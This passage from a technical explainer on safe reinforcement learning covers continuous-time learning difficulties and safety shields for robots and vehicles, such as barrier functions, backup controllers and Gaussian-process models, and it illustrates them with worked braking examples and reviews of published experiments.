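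Ogri and colleagues' filter also acts at irregular times, but they prove that a minimum time passes between two calculations and between two changes of action. The filter starts a calculation only after one of two signals has built up to a threshold. One signal tracks how much of the safety allowance remains, and the other tracks how far the held action differs from the one the ordinary controller would now choose. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the filter kept the spacecraft safe with fewer calculations than one that recomputed at fixed intervals.

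## How do continuous time and enforcement change the learning?

A shorter decision period lets an enforcer permit more actions, but it can make learning harder. The enforcer also changes the learner's experience, because the machine doesn't always take the action the learner proposed. A policy can therefore perform poorly even when the enforcer works perfectly.

### Why single actions stop mattering

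Many learners choose actions by estimating values. The value V(x) of a state x is the expected discounted reward from starting in x and following the learner's policy. The action value Q(x, u) is the expected discounted reward from starting in x, taking action u for one step, and then following the policy. The difference, Q(x, u) − V(x), is the advantage of u. Q-learning estimates Q from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate.

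Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit of reward per second, including its effect on later rewards. Choosing it gains 0.1 units over a step of 0.1 seconds, but only 0.001 over a step of 0.001 seconds. The state's value may be 50 in both cases, because it includes all future reward. A network whose estimates are wrong by up to 0.01 still ranks the two actions correctly at the longer step, but does little better than guessing at the shorter one.

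Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that this happens in general. Let r(x, u) be the reward per second, γ the discount factor per second and T the length of a step. Then

Q(x, u) = r(x, u)·T + γ^T·V(x′),

where x′ is the state after the step. The state can move only a distance proportional to T, so if V is smooth, V(x′) differs from V(x) by an amount proportional to T. Everything in the formula that depends on the action therefore shrinks with T, and Q(x, u) approaches V(x). In continuous time, Q would contain no information about which action is better.

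The proof needs V to be smooth, but V often isn't smooth near danger. If a crash carries a large penalty, V drops abruptly where the margin reaches zero. Accelerating there for even a thousandth of a second makes the crash unavoidable, so the disadvantage of accelerating stays large however short the time step. This difference between actions does shrink in ordinary driving, where the learner has to learn to drive well.

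The discount factor causes a simpler problem. A learner that multiplies rewards by 0.99 at every step mostly counts rewards from about the next 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at the longer step but a tenth of a second at the shorter one. At the shorter step, a crash would barely count in training a vehicle that needs 2.5 seconds to stop. Discounting by γ^T at each step fixes this, but the advantages still shrink.

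Tallec and colleagues made that correction and then tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common method that trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with a high Q. DDPG performed worse on two simulated walking robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, as the time steps became shorter. On a pendulum, its results became more variable as training went on.

### Random actions that cancel out

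Short steps also weaken exploration. Suppose a learner adds random noise to a robot's velocity, drawing a new value every T seconds with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The values partly cancel, so the typical displacement after N steps is T·√N metres. One second contains 1/T steps, which gives a displacement of √T metres. That is about 0.32 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds, but only 0.03 metres with steps of 0.001 seconds.

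The same thing happens if the learner occasionally picks a random action. Suppose the vehicle's policy always accelerates, but in 10 percent of steps the learner chooses at random between accelerating and braking, so it brakes in 5 percent of steps. With half-second steps, it soon learns what half a second of braking does. With steps of 0.1 seconds, braking for that long would require picking "brake" five times in a row, and the chance of that is about one in 3 million. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the vehicle moves almost exactly as if it accelerated steadily at 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7 m/s². Tallec and colleagues prove that as the steps shrink, this kind of exploration always turns into such a steady average.

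The remedy is noise with a memory. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process z follows

dz = −κz dt + σ dB,

where dB is a small random push and the first term pulls z back towards zero. Its value persists for roughly 1/κ seconds, however short the steps are. With κ = 1 per second and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the robot's typical displacement after a second is about 0.86 metres at both step lengths. If the learner chooses from a list of actions, it can add such noise to the estimated advantage of each action before it picks the highest. Persistent noise also carries the machine further towards danger, so an enforcer matters more while the learner explores this way.

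Policy-gradient methods don't need to rank actions by Q, but short steps can hurt them too. The estimate described earlier adds up ∇ log π(u | x) over all steps and multiplies the sum by the total reward. If the policy draws fresh noise at every step, each step adds another random term of about the same size, so the sum's random error grows with √N, where N is the number of steps. Shortening the steps from 0.1 to 0.001 seconds makes that error ten times as large. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) cites a 2006 proof by Munos that the variance of policy gradients can become infinite as the steps shrink. One remedy is to hold each action for several steps. Another, proposed in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025), is to learn a policy that has no randomness, directly in continuous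 time.

### Learning a rate

Since the advantage shrinks in proportion to T, a learner can divide it by T:

A(x, u) = (Q(x, u) − V(x))/T.

In the example with 1 unit per second, the A values of the two actions differ by 1 at every step length. Baird proposed learning A in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks. They train one network for V and another for A, and combine them as Q = V + T·A. They also force A to be zero for the policy's own action. Otherwise, different pairs of V and A could give the same Q.

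The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the networks, has to shrink in proportion to the time step T. If it shrinks faster, the networks' parameters never move from their starting values in the limit of short steps. If it shrinks more slowly, the parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time.

In tests averaged over five runs, the method performed reasonably at every step length on the pendulum, Ant and a two-legged walker. On Half-Cheetah, the results still seemed to depend on step length, and on a cart with a pole they were too noisy to interpret. Tallec and colleagues didn't test policy-gradient methods such as PPO. They also point out that their set-up still has a flaw, because the learner's memory always held the same number of steps. A memory of a million steps covers 28 hours of experience at 0.1 seconds per step, but 17 minutes at 0.001 seconds.

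Researchers have since looked for methods that need only one network. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different action value, V + A/β, where β is the discount rate for future rewards. If β is 0.1 per second, the better action in the example scores 10 units higher, whatever the step length. Averaging this value over the policy's actions gives V, so the learner doesn't need to estimate V separately.

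Their method learns from recorded steps by dividing each change in the state by the step length T. If random disturbances shake the machine, the random part of that change is proportional to √T, so dividing by T leaves an error proportional to 1/√T. Shortening T from 0.1 to 0.001 seconds makes each measurement ten times as noisy, so the learner needs about 100 times as many measurements. Long steps also cause problems. According to *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025), the mismatch between continuous motion and discrete data limits how well Q-learning, PPO and similar methods can perform. Yao and colleagues conclude that shorter steps don't necessarily produce a better policy when the amount of data is fixed. Their guarantee holds only locally, and only for estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, which excludes most neural networks.

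Policy gradients also have continuous-time versions. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) builds one on the advantage per second. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports large improvements over a discrete-time algorithm and attributes them to accounting for what happens between steps. The trained policies performed about equally well when tested at different step lengths, which suggests that the difficulty with short steps lies in learning a good policy rather than in using it.

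### Running the learner and the enforcer at different rates

The enforcer and the learner can have different decision periods. Suppose the learner chooses an acceleration every half second, while the enforcer checks it every hundredth of a second. The vehicle is 15 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the learner proposes full acceleration. An enforcer that could act only every half second would have to reject this at once. The faster one lets the vehicle accelerate for 0.16 seconds, then brakes for the remaining 0.34. The learner still chooses only every half second, so differences between actions remain large enough to detect.

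However, the learner's record of that step is now misleading. It pairs a proposal to accelerate for half a second with a drop in speed from 10 to about 9 m/s, so the enforcer has become part of the dynamics the learner observes.

A fixed control period isn't always best. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) gives the example of cars that need few control updates on an empty road but many near a junction. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learner chooses both an action and the time until its next decision, while a shield can override it. For a simulated pendulum, the learner reached intervals of 0.385 seconds when trained with the shield and 0.266 seconds when trained without it. For a cart with a pole, the intervals were 0.308 and 0.167 seconds. The shield made longer intervals possible in these tests, perhaps because the learner could rely on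 it in emergencies.

If intervals vary, the learner has to account for their length when it weights rewards. De Asis and Sutton multiply each reward by the length of its interval and discount it by the total time elapsed when it arrives. The usual formula doesn't discount the first reward, which doesn't affect the choice of policy when all intervals are equal. They tested the change on a simulated motor arm whose intervals varied randomly and occasionally lasted about a second. With both versions properly tuned, the corrected formula never did worse than the usual one, and it helped more when the intervals were longer.

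### Shielding during or after training

An engineer can add an enforcer, also called a shield, before or after training. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two options on a simulated cruise control that should follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent that trained with the shield had an average penalty of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for one that received the same shield only after training.

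The second agent had learned its policy without restrictions. Suppose a car has learned to follow 5 metres behind its leader, and a shield is then added that enforces a gap of at least 20 metres. At 20 metres the policy still accelerates, because that was the right way to close a large gap during training. The shield makes the car brake, the gap widens, and the policy accelerates again. If the car had trained with the shield, it might have learned to hold a steady gap just above 20 metres.

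Choosing the corrections more carefully didn't help much. The shield often permits several actions when it rejects one, and in the comparison above it picked among them at random. When Brorholt and colleagues optimised this choice for low cost, the cost fell only to 10,768, and interventions rose by 29 percent. When they used the agent's own estimates to choose, the cost was 11,493. The problem therefore lay mostly in the policy rather than the choice of corrections.

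The same tendency appeared in the other test systems. For the bouncing ball, training with the shield also led to a simpler strategy and faster learning, because the agent didn't spend time exploring unsafe states. The results favour early shielding for a machine that will keep its shield, but they don't show how the agent would behave if the shield were removed.

### Which action should the learner record?

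When the enforcer replaces an action, the learner can store either the action it proposed or the action the machine carried out. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these options as part of a study with 880 trained agents, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

Storing the executed action matches each action with its actual effect. If the learner proposed "accelerate" and the vehicle braked, the result is stored under "brake". But a Q-learner that never stores the rejected proposal gets no evidence about it. Its value estimate for "accelerate" may stay too high, which leads it to propose accelerating again.

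For policy gradients, storing the executed action can cause a more basic error. The formula assumes that the policy chose the recorded action, but the enforcer may have chosen it instead. Suppose the vehicle is at the edge of its safe set, where the enforcer turns every proposal into braking. All proposals then earn the same reward, so the learner should not come to prefer any of them. If it stores its proposals, their contributions to the gradient cancel on average. If it stores "brake" every time, each positive reward makes braking more likely and each negative one makes it less likely, whether or not braking was useful.

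*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the estimate remains correct on average if it uses the probability of the proposed action. But the learner then finds that proposing to accelerate near an obstacle is harmless, which is true only while the enforcer is there.

Hamilton and colleagues found that the option with an enforcer that worked best was storing the agent's proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the enforcer intervened. They also describe storing two records, one for the executed action and one for the rejected action with its simulated outcome, but they didn't test this.

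### When many proposals have the same result

An enforcer that picks the nearest permitted action can also keep the learner from finding out how to improve, because it can turn many proposals into the same action. With the barrier function from earlier and κ = 1, a vehicle 15 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s has to brake at 3 m/s² or more, so every proposed acceleration from −3 to +2 m/s² results in −3 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

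Suppose braking at 3.5 m/s² would earn more reward because it recovers more electricity, but the policy currently proposes +1. Methods such as DDPG improve a policy by following the slope of Q with respect to the action. Proposing +0.9 leads to the same braking as +1, so even a perfectly accurate Q is flat there, and the learner can remain stuck although a better action is available.

Some engineers treat the enforcer as part of the policy and differentiate through the correction, but this creates another problem. For the earlier robot half a metre from a wall, the correction lowers only the speed towards the wall. A small change in the proposed speed towards the wall doesn't affect the executed action, so the policy can't learn how fast to approach. Changes in the speed along the wall reach the executed action unchanged, so the policy can still learn that speed.

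Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the correction is part of the policy or part of the environment, so the two designs differ only in how well the learner approaches that reward. For algorithms that choose actions at random and learn only V, the updates are also identical. For deterministic policies, aliasing did more damage in their experiments when the correction was part of the policy. When it was part of the environment, the learner had to estimate Q from data, and errors in the estimate could leave a slope where the true Q was flat.

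The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. For a proposal of +1 m/s², the distance is 4 and the penalty is 16w, where w is a weight the engineer chooses. At +0.9 it falls to about 15.2w, so the penalty pushes the learner towards −3. Q is no longer flat below −3, so once the learner gets there, it can find that −3.5 is better still. With suitable penalties, the design with the correction inside the policy matched or outperformed the other design in a range of tasks.

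The penalty also changes the goal. If w is large, the learner may stay far from the obstacle to avoid corrections, even though the corrections do no harm. The analysis also assumes that the permitted actions form a single convex set, with no gaps. A car that can pass a post on the left or the right has two separate sets of permitted directions, and the permitted direction nearest to the learner's choice may switch suddenly from one side to the other.

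### Learners that come to rely on the enforcer

Hamilton and colleagues tested each agent with and without its enforcer. In their main task, a simulated spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 m/s, and the enforcer limited its speed according to the distance between them. The table shows the success rates of agents trained with PPO and an enforcer based on a backup controller.

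| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with enforcer | Success without enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the agents clearly depended on the enforcer, and the penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. In three dimensions, the agents trained with a penalty did equally well without the enforcer. On a simpler pendulum task, all agents succeeded with or without it. Each result averages only ten agents, and the researchers say that whether an agent becomes dependent is partly due to chance.

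When agents were tested without an enforcer, the most consistently successful ones had also trained without one, with a penalty for breaking the rules. Training this way is an option in a simulator, where violations do no harm. An agent's dependence on the enforcer matters less if the enforcer will always be there, but it leaves the machine with a worse policy if the enforcer fails.

Agents generally learned more from enforcers that switched to a backup controller at the last moment than from those that made the smallest possible correction. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that late switching leaves the agent more freedom to explore and so gives it more varied experience.

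### Can training make the enforcer unnecessary?

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier-function filter during training to try to produce policies that stay safe without it. The filter corrects each action, and the reward falls when the policy proposes an action that violates the barrier condition or differs from the corrected one. With a single condition, a short formula gives the nearest permitted action, so the filter needs no optimisation program and could run in 4,096 simulated environments at once.

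In the main simulation, a robot that set its velocity directly had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or walls. The researchers tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

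A policy trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no safety measures, which is strong evidence that it had come to depend on the filter. Adding the safety reward largely prevented this, but the reward alone worked almost as well as the two together. The difference, 91.9 versus 92.7 percent, is smaller than the sampling error of 1,000 tests.

The filter helped more when the robot's motion was noisy. In tests without a filter, policies trained for those conditions succeeded 91.7 percent of the time if they had trained with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6 percent with the reward alone. The gap is about three times the sampling error, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. The filter also kept the robot from breaking the safety rules during training, which the reward alone can't do.

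Yang and colleagues write that the method enables safe deployment without a filter, and they used it to train a humanoid robot. Their theorem doesn't support this claim, because it covers only a simple system that is still following a safe controller. It also applies only at the moments when the controller acts, and it allows small violations that disappear as the time steps get shorter. The only support for removing the filter is therefore experimental, and in the navigation test, removing it raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000.

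## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are not known in advance?

The enforcers described so far need a model of what the machine can do next. For a real vehicle, someone has to supply the braking strength B, which depends on the tyres, the load and the weather. If nobody knows B exactly, the enforcer has to rely on assumptions and measurements.

### Why every method assumes something

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and one of them causes a crash, but nobody knows which. An enforcer has no observations before the first press, so it makes the same choice whichever button is dangerous, and in one of the two cases that choice causes a crash. If it chooses at random, the probability of a crash is still at least one half in one of the cases. Pressing neither button doesn't solve the problem if the machine is already moving, because it may crash without any input.

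No learning algorithm can guarantee safety from the first step without assuming something. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) compares what different methods need. Some need a recovery controller or a way to reset the machine, which may be unrealistic for many physical systems. Others need a safe region to start from and an assumption about how smoothly the dynamics vary. The method in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) needs no prior model of the machine but assumes that the dynamics are linear.

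### What the worst case costs

At 10 m/s, with a decision every half second, the vehicle may accelerate only if the gap covers half a second of acceleration and the stop from 11 m/s afterwards:

5.25 + 11²/(2B).

The table shows this gap for four assumptions about the brakes, and what happens if the road is wet and B is really 3 m/s².

| Assumed braking strength | Gap needed to accelerate | Result on the wet road |
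|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 20.4 m | Overruns by 5.0 m |
| At least 3.5 m/s² | 22.5 m | Overruns by 2.9 m |
| 3 m/s² | 25.4 m | Stops at the obstacle |
| At least 2 m/s² | 35.5 m | Stops 10.1 m short |

With the dry-road assumption, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s. The cautious assumption of 2 m/s² prevents this, but it requires 35.5 metres even on a dry road, where 20.4 metres would be enough. If measurements on the dry road show that B is at least 3.5 m/s², the required distance on that road falls to 22.5 metres.

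Collecting this evidence need not take long. Suppose a sensor measures the deceleration once per decision, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 m/s². The average of n independent measurements then has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the measurements average 4 m/s², the engineer needs 39 of them to be 99.9 percent confident that B is at least 3.5 m/s², because 3.09/√n must be below 0.5. A full stop from 10 m/s lasts five decision periods, so eight stops provide enough measurements.

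The vehicle can make these stops on an empty road, but many machines can't gather the important data as safely. To measure how a pole on a cart behaves at a steep angle, an engineer has to let it lean that far. The enforcer prevents this because, without that data, it can't verify that the cart could recover. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes this circular problem, in which a large bound on the disturbance usually leads to a small safe set and so limits the learner's exploration.

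The learner can expand its safe set gradually. Data from near the edge of the current set may justify a slightly larger one, and the learner can then collect data a little further out. This works only if the system behaves similarly in neighbouring states, so many of these methods assume that the dynamics are smooth.

### Updating the disturbance bound

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safe set for the worst disturbance within a given bound. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) place a learning controller inside a second controller that uses such a set to enforce safety. They learn the disturbances during operation, so the second controller no longer has to allow for every disturbance the designer thought possible. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* makes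 a similar criticism of robust model predictive control, which plans for a fixed range of errors and stays conservative because it never updates its model.

Akametalu (2017) shows in slides how a quadrotor learned to fly under this kind of protection. Its initial controller did nothing, so the quadrotor dropped and the safe controller took over. The learner then began to experiment, and after about a minute the quadrotor could roughly follow its planned path. The experiment dates from 2014, when the same group published *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*.

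A learned bound can be wrong, which makes the safe set computed from it too large. Fisac and colleagues therefore keep testing the model between updates, using Bayesian statistics to judge how well new observations support it, and adjust the enforcer accordingly. In Akametalu's version, the enforcer has many candidates for the set of unsafe states and starts with the smallest. For the vehicle, this would mean assuming strong brakes until measurements show otherwise. But if the vehicle first brakes when its margin is already zero, those measurements come too late.

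Updating the safe set also takes time. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a computation that took three days. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) reduces the work by starting each new computation from the previous safe set. Earlier researchers had proved that the result is either exact or conservative. The method also splits large systems into smaller parts, and the paper demonstrates it on a ten-dimensional quadcopter model in unknown wind.

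### Estimates that include their own uncertainty

Many of these methods use a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives a standard deviation for every estimate. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related. Goodall and Belardinelli, whose shield is described below, use a common kernel. With one variable, it is

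k(x, x′) = α²·exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where α is the typical size of the function's values and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly they can change.

Suppose the vehicle's real acceleration is a + w, where a is the commanded acceleration and w is an unknown effect that depends on speed. Let α be 1 m/s² and ℓ be 5 m/s. Before any measurement, the standard deviation of w is 1 m/s² at every speed. An exact measurement at one speed reduces it at another to

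α√(1 − ρ²), with ρ = k(x, x′)/α².

After a measurement at 10 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s² at 11 m/s but still 0.99 m/s² at 20 m/s. The learner therefore has to approach high speeds gradually if the enforcer permits only actions whose effects are reasonably certain.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines such estimates with a control barrier function. Suppose the estimate of w is 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the designer allows for three standard deviations. Then w may be as high as 2 m/s², so full braking may deliver only 2 m/s² and the margin becomes h = d − v²/4. At 10 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, h is 25 metres. With κ = 1, the barrier condition is

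a + w ≤ 2 × (25/10 − 1) = 3 m/s²,

so the learner may accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². If further measurements reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, w is at most 0.8 and the learner may use its full 2 m/s².

According to the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, the method of Cheng and colleagues requires affine barrier functions, which are weighted sums of the state variables plus a constant. These are easy to compute but overly conservative. For a vehicle that can reliably brake at 4 m/s² and travels at up to 20 m/s, one valid affine function is h = d − 5v, where d is the gap in metres and v is the speed in m/s. At 10 m/s it requires a gap of 50 metres, although the vehicle can stop in 12.5 metres.

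The choice of kernel is also an assumption about how w varies. If the tyres suddenly start to slide at a certain speed, w jumps there. A Gaussian process whose kernel is suited to gradual changes may then give a wrong estimate with a small standard deviation just beyond that speed.

### Proofs that include unknown quantities

An engineer can also write down the equations of motion, prove that the enforcer is safe if they hold, and check during operation whether the machine's motion matches them. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Fulton and Platzer did this in 2018 with two monitors. The controller monitor permits only actions covered by the proof, and the model monitor checks whether the machine's motion agrees with the equations.

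A model with a braking deceleration of B = 4 m/s² predicts that half a second of full braking slows the vehicle from 10 to 8 m/s. On the wet road it slows only to 8.5 m/s, so the model monitor detects the error. But if the vehicle started braking 12.5 metres from the obstacle, the stopping distance the model predicts, it has 7.9 metres left and needs 12 to stop. The safety proof applied only while the model was accurate, and the monitor detected the error too late for any action to prevent the crash.

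Könighofer and colleagues explain that once the model has failed, the learner may choose actions outside the verified list. Fulton and Platzer's method can include the distance from the modelled states in the learning process, which guides the learner back to states where the proof applies. This makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, include the unknown quantities in the proof itself. They object that Gaussian-process methods don't give rigorous guarantees under assumptions that engineers can easily check. In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point, and its real acceleration is

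a = θu + φ,

where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield's rule contains bounds on these constants, and an expert proves it safe for all values within the bounds. As measurements tighten the bounds, the shield permits more actions without needing a new proof.

Suppose the vehicle obeys the same equation. A command of +1 m/s² produces an acceleration of 1.0 m/s², and a command of −1 m/s² produces −0.6 m/s². Without measurement noise, this gives θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.2, so full braking, u = −4, slows the vehicle at 3 m/s². The learner can therefore work out how strong full braking is from two gentle manoeuvres. This works only if the equation also holds under hard braking, which it wouldn't if the tyres began to slide.

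When measurements are noisy, the shield combines many of them to obtain bounds that hold with high probability. Each inference may use up part of the permitted probability of error (the safety budget). Feng and colleagues also show that an agent can learn to manage this budget.

The unknown quantity can vary from place to place. Suppose the vehicle drives over hills whose slope can push it forward by up to 2 m/s², and full braking still slows it by at least 2 m/s². It can then stop from 10 m/s within 25 metres. If the road is level where the vehicle is now and the push changes by at most 0.02 m/s² per metre, the push can't exceed 0.5 m/s² within those 25 metres. Full braking then slows the vehicle by at least 3.5 m/s², so it can stop within 14.3 metres. If the level spot was instead measured 50 metres back, the push may already be 1 m/s² and could reach 1.5 m/s² over the next 25 metres. Full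 braking is then only guaranteed to slow the vehicle by 2.5 m/s², so it has to allow 20 metres.

### A shield that learns the machine's motion

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield predicts the machine's motion with Gaussian processes, so the designer doesn't have to supply complete equations of motion. Like Bastani's shield, it checks whether a backup controller could still rescue the machine after the learner's action. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state to cover the states that might really occur. It accepts the learner's action only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies in a set where the backup controller can keep the machine forever.

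A separate Gaussian process predicts how each state variable will change. Each prediction starts from an uncertain state, so the ellipsoids must account for errors carried over from earlier steps as well as disturbances and missing data. The exact distribution of the predicted state is too difficult to calculate, so the shield approximates it at every step with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.

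The learner trains inside the learned model. It starts from recorded states and simulates 16 steps of its own policy without the shield, so it can try dangerous actions without harming the machine. If a simulated run becomes unsafe, it ends and earns no further reward. The simulated machine always carries out the action the learner proposed, which also avoids the misleading records that enforcement can create.

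#### What the theorem promises

If the machine starts in the backup controller's safe set and each check is wrong with probability at most ε_t, the probability of a violation during T steps is at most the sum of these bounds, or T·ε_t if they are all equal.

The paper gives two different values for ε_t. The caption of the results table gives 10⁻⁵, which would guarantee a safety probability of 0.998 over 200 steps and 0.99 over 1,000. But the table lists 0.98 for most of the 200-step tasks and 0.90 for the 1,000-step tasks, which correspond to 10⁻⁴, the value in the list of settings and the description of the hardest task. The two driving tasks are listed at 0.99, which fits neither value over 200 steps. A bound of 0.98 still allows a violation in one run out of 50.

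The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The designer has a backup controller and a set in which it keeps the machine safe despite the disturbances.
- The machine's dynamics and the backup controller respond smoothly enough to small changes.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that their errors stay within the uncertainty they report.
- The predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution closely enough.

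The first assumption brings back some of the knowledge of the dynamics that the method was meant to do without. For the cart-pole and several other tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli designed the backup controller from a linear approximation of the true dynamics. An engineer with an unfamiliar machine would need another way to obtain such a controller.

The researchers tested the last assumption with 5,000 simulated samples at each prediction step. The distributions were mostly close to Gaussian on the cart-pole, but in the first obstacle task 13 of the 21 predictions failed at least one test. They suggest that their approximate sampling may explain some failures. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about errors that happen once in 10,000 predictions, because 5,000 samples would contain such an error only about 40 percent of the time.

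The size of the ellipsoids is another weakness. Each extends 3.82 standard deviations from the prediction, which is enough to meet the tolerance for a single limit, such as the largest permitted pole angle. But with four state variables, each ellipsoid contains only about 99.4 percent of a Gaussian distribution, not 99.99 percent. A check may also cover several limits and many predicted points in time, and the proof doesn't divide the tolerance among them.

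#### What happened in the experiments

At the end of training, the shielded learner's measured safety probability was 1.000 on all ten simulated tasks. It had the highest average reward among the methods that were always safe on seven tasks, counting two ties. Two of the competing methods, including Bastani's, knew the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. Using a learned model therefore didn't put the shield at an obvious disadvantage, although the differences in reward are often uncertain because there were only five training runs.

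Safety during learning is harder to achieve, as the early violations above showed. The algorithm also starts with a store of random experience, and the theorem doesn't cover how the machine collects it. The researchers report that at the end of training, the learned policy could still be unsafe without the shield.

The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables and three motors. It earned one point per step for staying upright and more for moving forward. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learner never controlled the robot, which stayed upright and scored exactly 1,000 points.

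This happened because the backup controller could stabilise the robot only in a tiny region around its upright position, so almost every state the robot encountered counted as unrecoverable. The evidence for that region is also weaker than a proof, because Goodall and Belardinelli checked each candidate region with 256 random simulations. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence.

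The calculations may also be too slow for a real machine. With 1,000 recorded measurements and a shield that looked 20 steps ahead, the analytic method took 1.65 seconds to choose one action on the cart-pole, and a pole can fall over in less than two seconds. Using 5,000 random samples instead of the analytic method took 35.6 seconds and supported only a tolerance of about one in 1,000.

### Learning the probability of harm

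A shield for a system with random outcomes can learn the probabilities of those outcomes instead of a formula for the machine's motion. If an action's true probability of harm is 10 percent, 20 trials have a 12 percent chance of all being harmless, and a shield that uses the observed frequency would then treat the action as completely safe. Using an upper confidence limit is more cautious, because after 20 harmless trials the 95 percent limit on the probability of harm is still almost 14 percent.

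The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues works with such ranges. Its model is a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary chooses the worst transition probabilities that the data leave possible. The shield also keeps track of the risk the agent may still take. Suppose the whole run has a risk budget of 0.1 and one action causes harm with probability 0.1. After the agent has taken this action once, its remaining budget b must satisfy

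0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.1,

so b is zero and it may take no further risks. This prevents the accumulation of risk described earlier, where a shield with a 10 percent limit let an agent reach a total risk of 34 percent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the learned model, their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement, while theirs stayed safe and allowed higher rewards as the number of samples grew. But the method needs data from earlier operation or a simulator before it can protect the agent. It also needs a finite summary of the state, so a machine with a continuous state has to be simplified first.

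Hashimoto and colleagues generalise between states by assuming a linear Markov decision process. In this model, the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of a few unknown components, and the weights are known for every state and action. For example, the designer may know that one stretch of road behaves 30 percent like ice and 70 percent like dry asphalt, without knowing how the vehicle behaves on either. Measurements from any stretch then help predict the vehicle's behaviour on all the others.

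For each state and action, the method estimates the probability of staying in a candidate safe set and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce. A deletion loop like the one for grid cells then removes states in which no action gives a high enough probability. For continuous states, the method also subtracts an allowance for the distance between grid points.

A designer can't use the same data to select the set and to certify it. If someone tests 100 unsuitable sets at 95 percent confidence, about five may pass by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the chosen set with fresh data from independent runs, which requires a machine that can start again from a known state. They describe the procedure only as a practical template if a designer reuses the selection data instead.

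The certificate also covers only a limited number of steps. If it guarantees a 99.9 percent probability that the machine will stay in the set for one step, it guarantees only about a 37 percent probability that the machine will stay there throughout 1,000 steps, though leaving the set doesn't always cause harm. The designer therefore has to choose the tolerance based on the length of the whole run.

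### When the dynamics change

Measurements from a dry road can become misleading when it rains. Suppose an enforcer estimates B from the average of 39 dry-road measurements of about 4 m/s², and then the road gets wet and the measurements fall to about 3. The enforcer needs another 121 measurements before its lower bound falls to the true value if it averages all its data, or 20 if it averages only the latest 39. Even those 20 take three full stops to collect, and the enforcer overestimates B until then.

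The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues have a more serious problem in this situation. They replace a bound only when the new one is tighter, which is correct for a constant. If dry-road measurements establish that B is at least 3.5 m/s², later measurements on a wet road can't loosen that bound. The expert would have to include the possible change in the model from the start.

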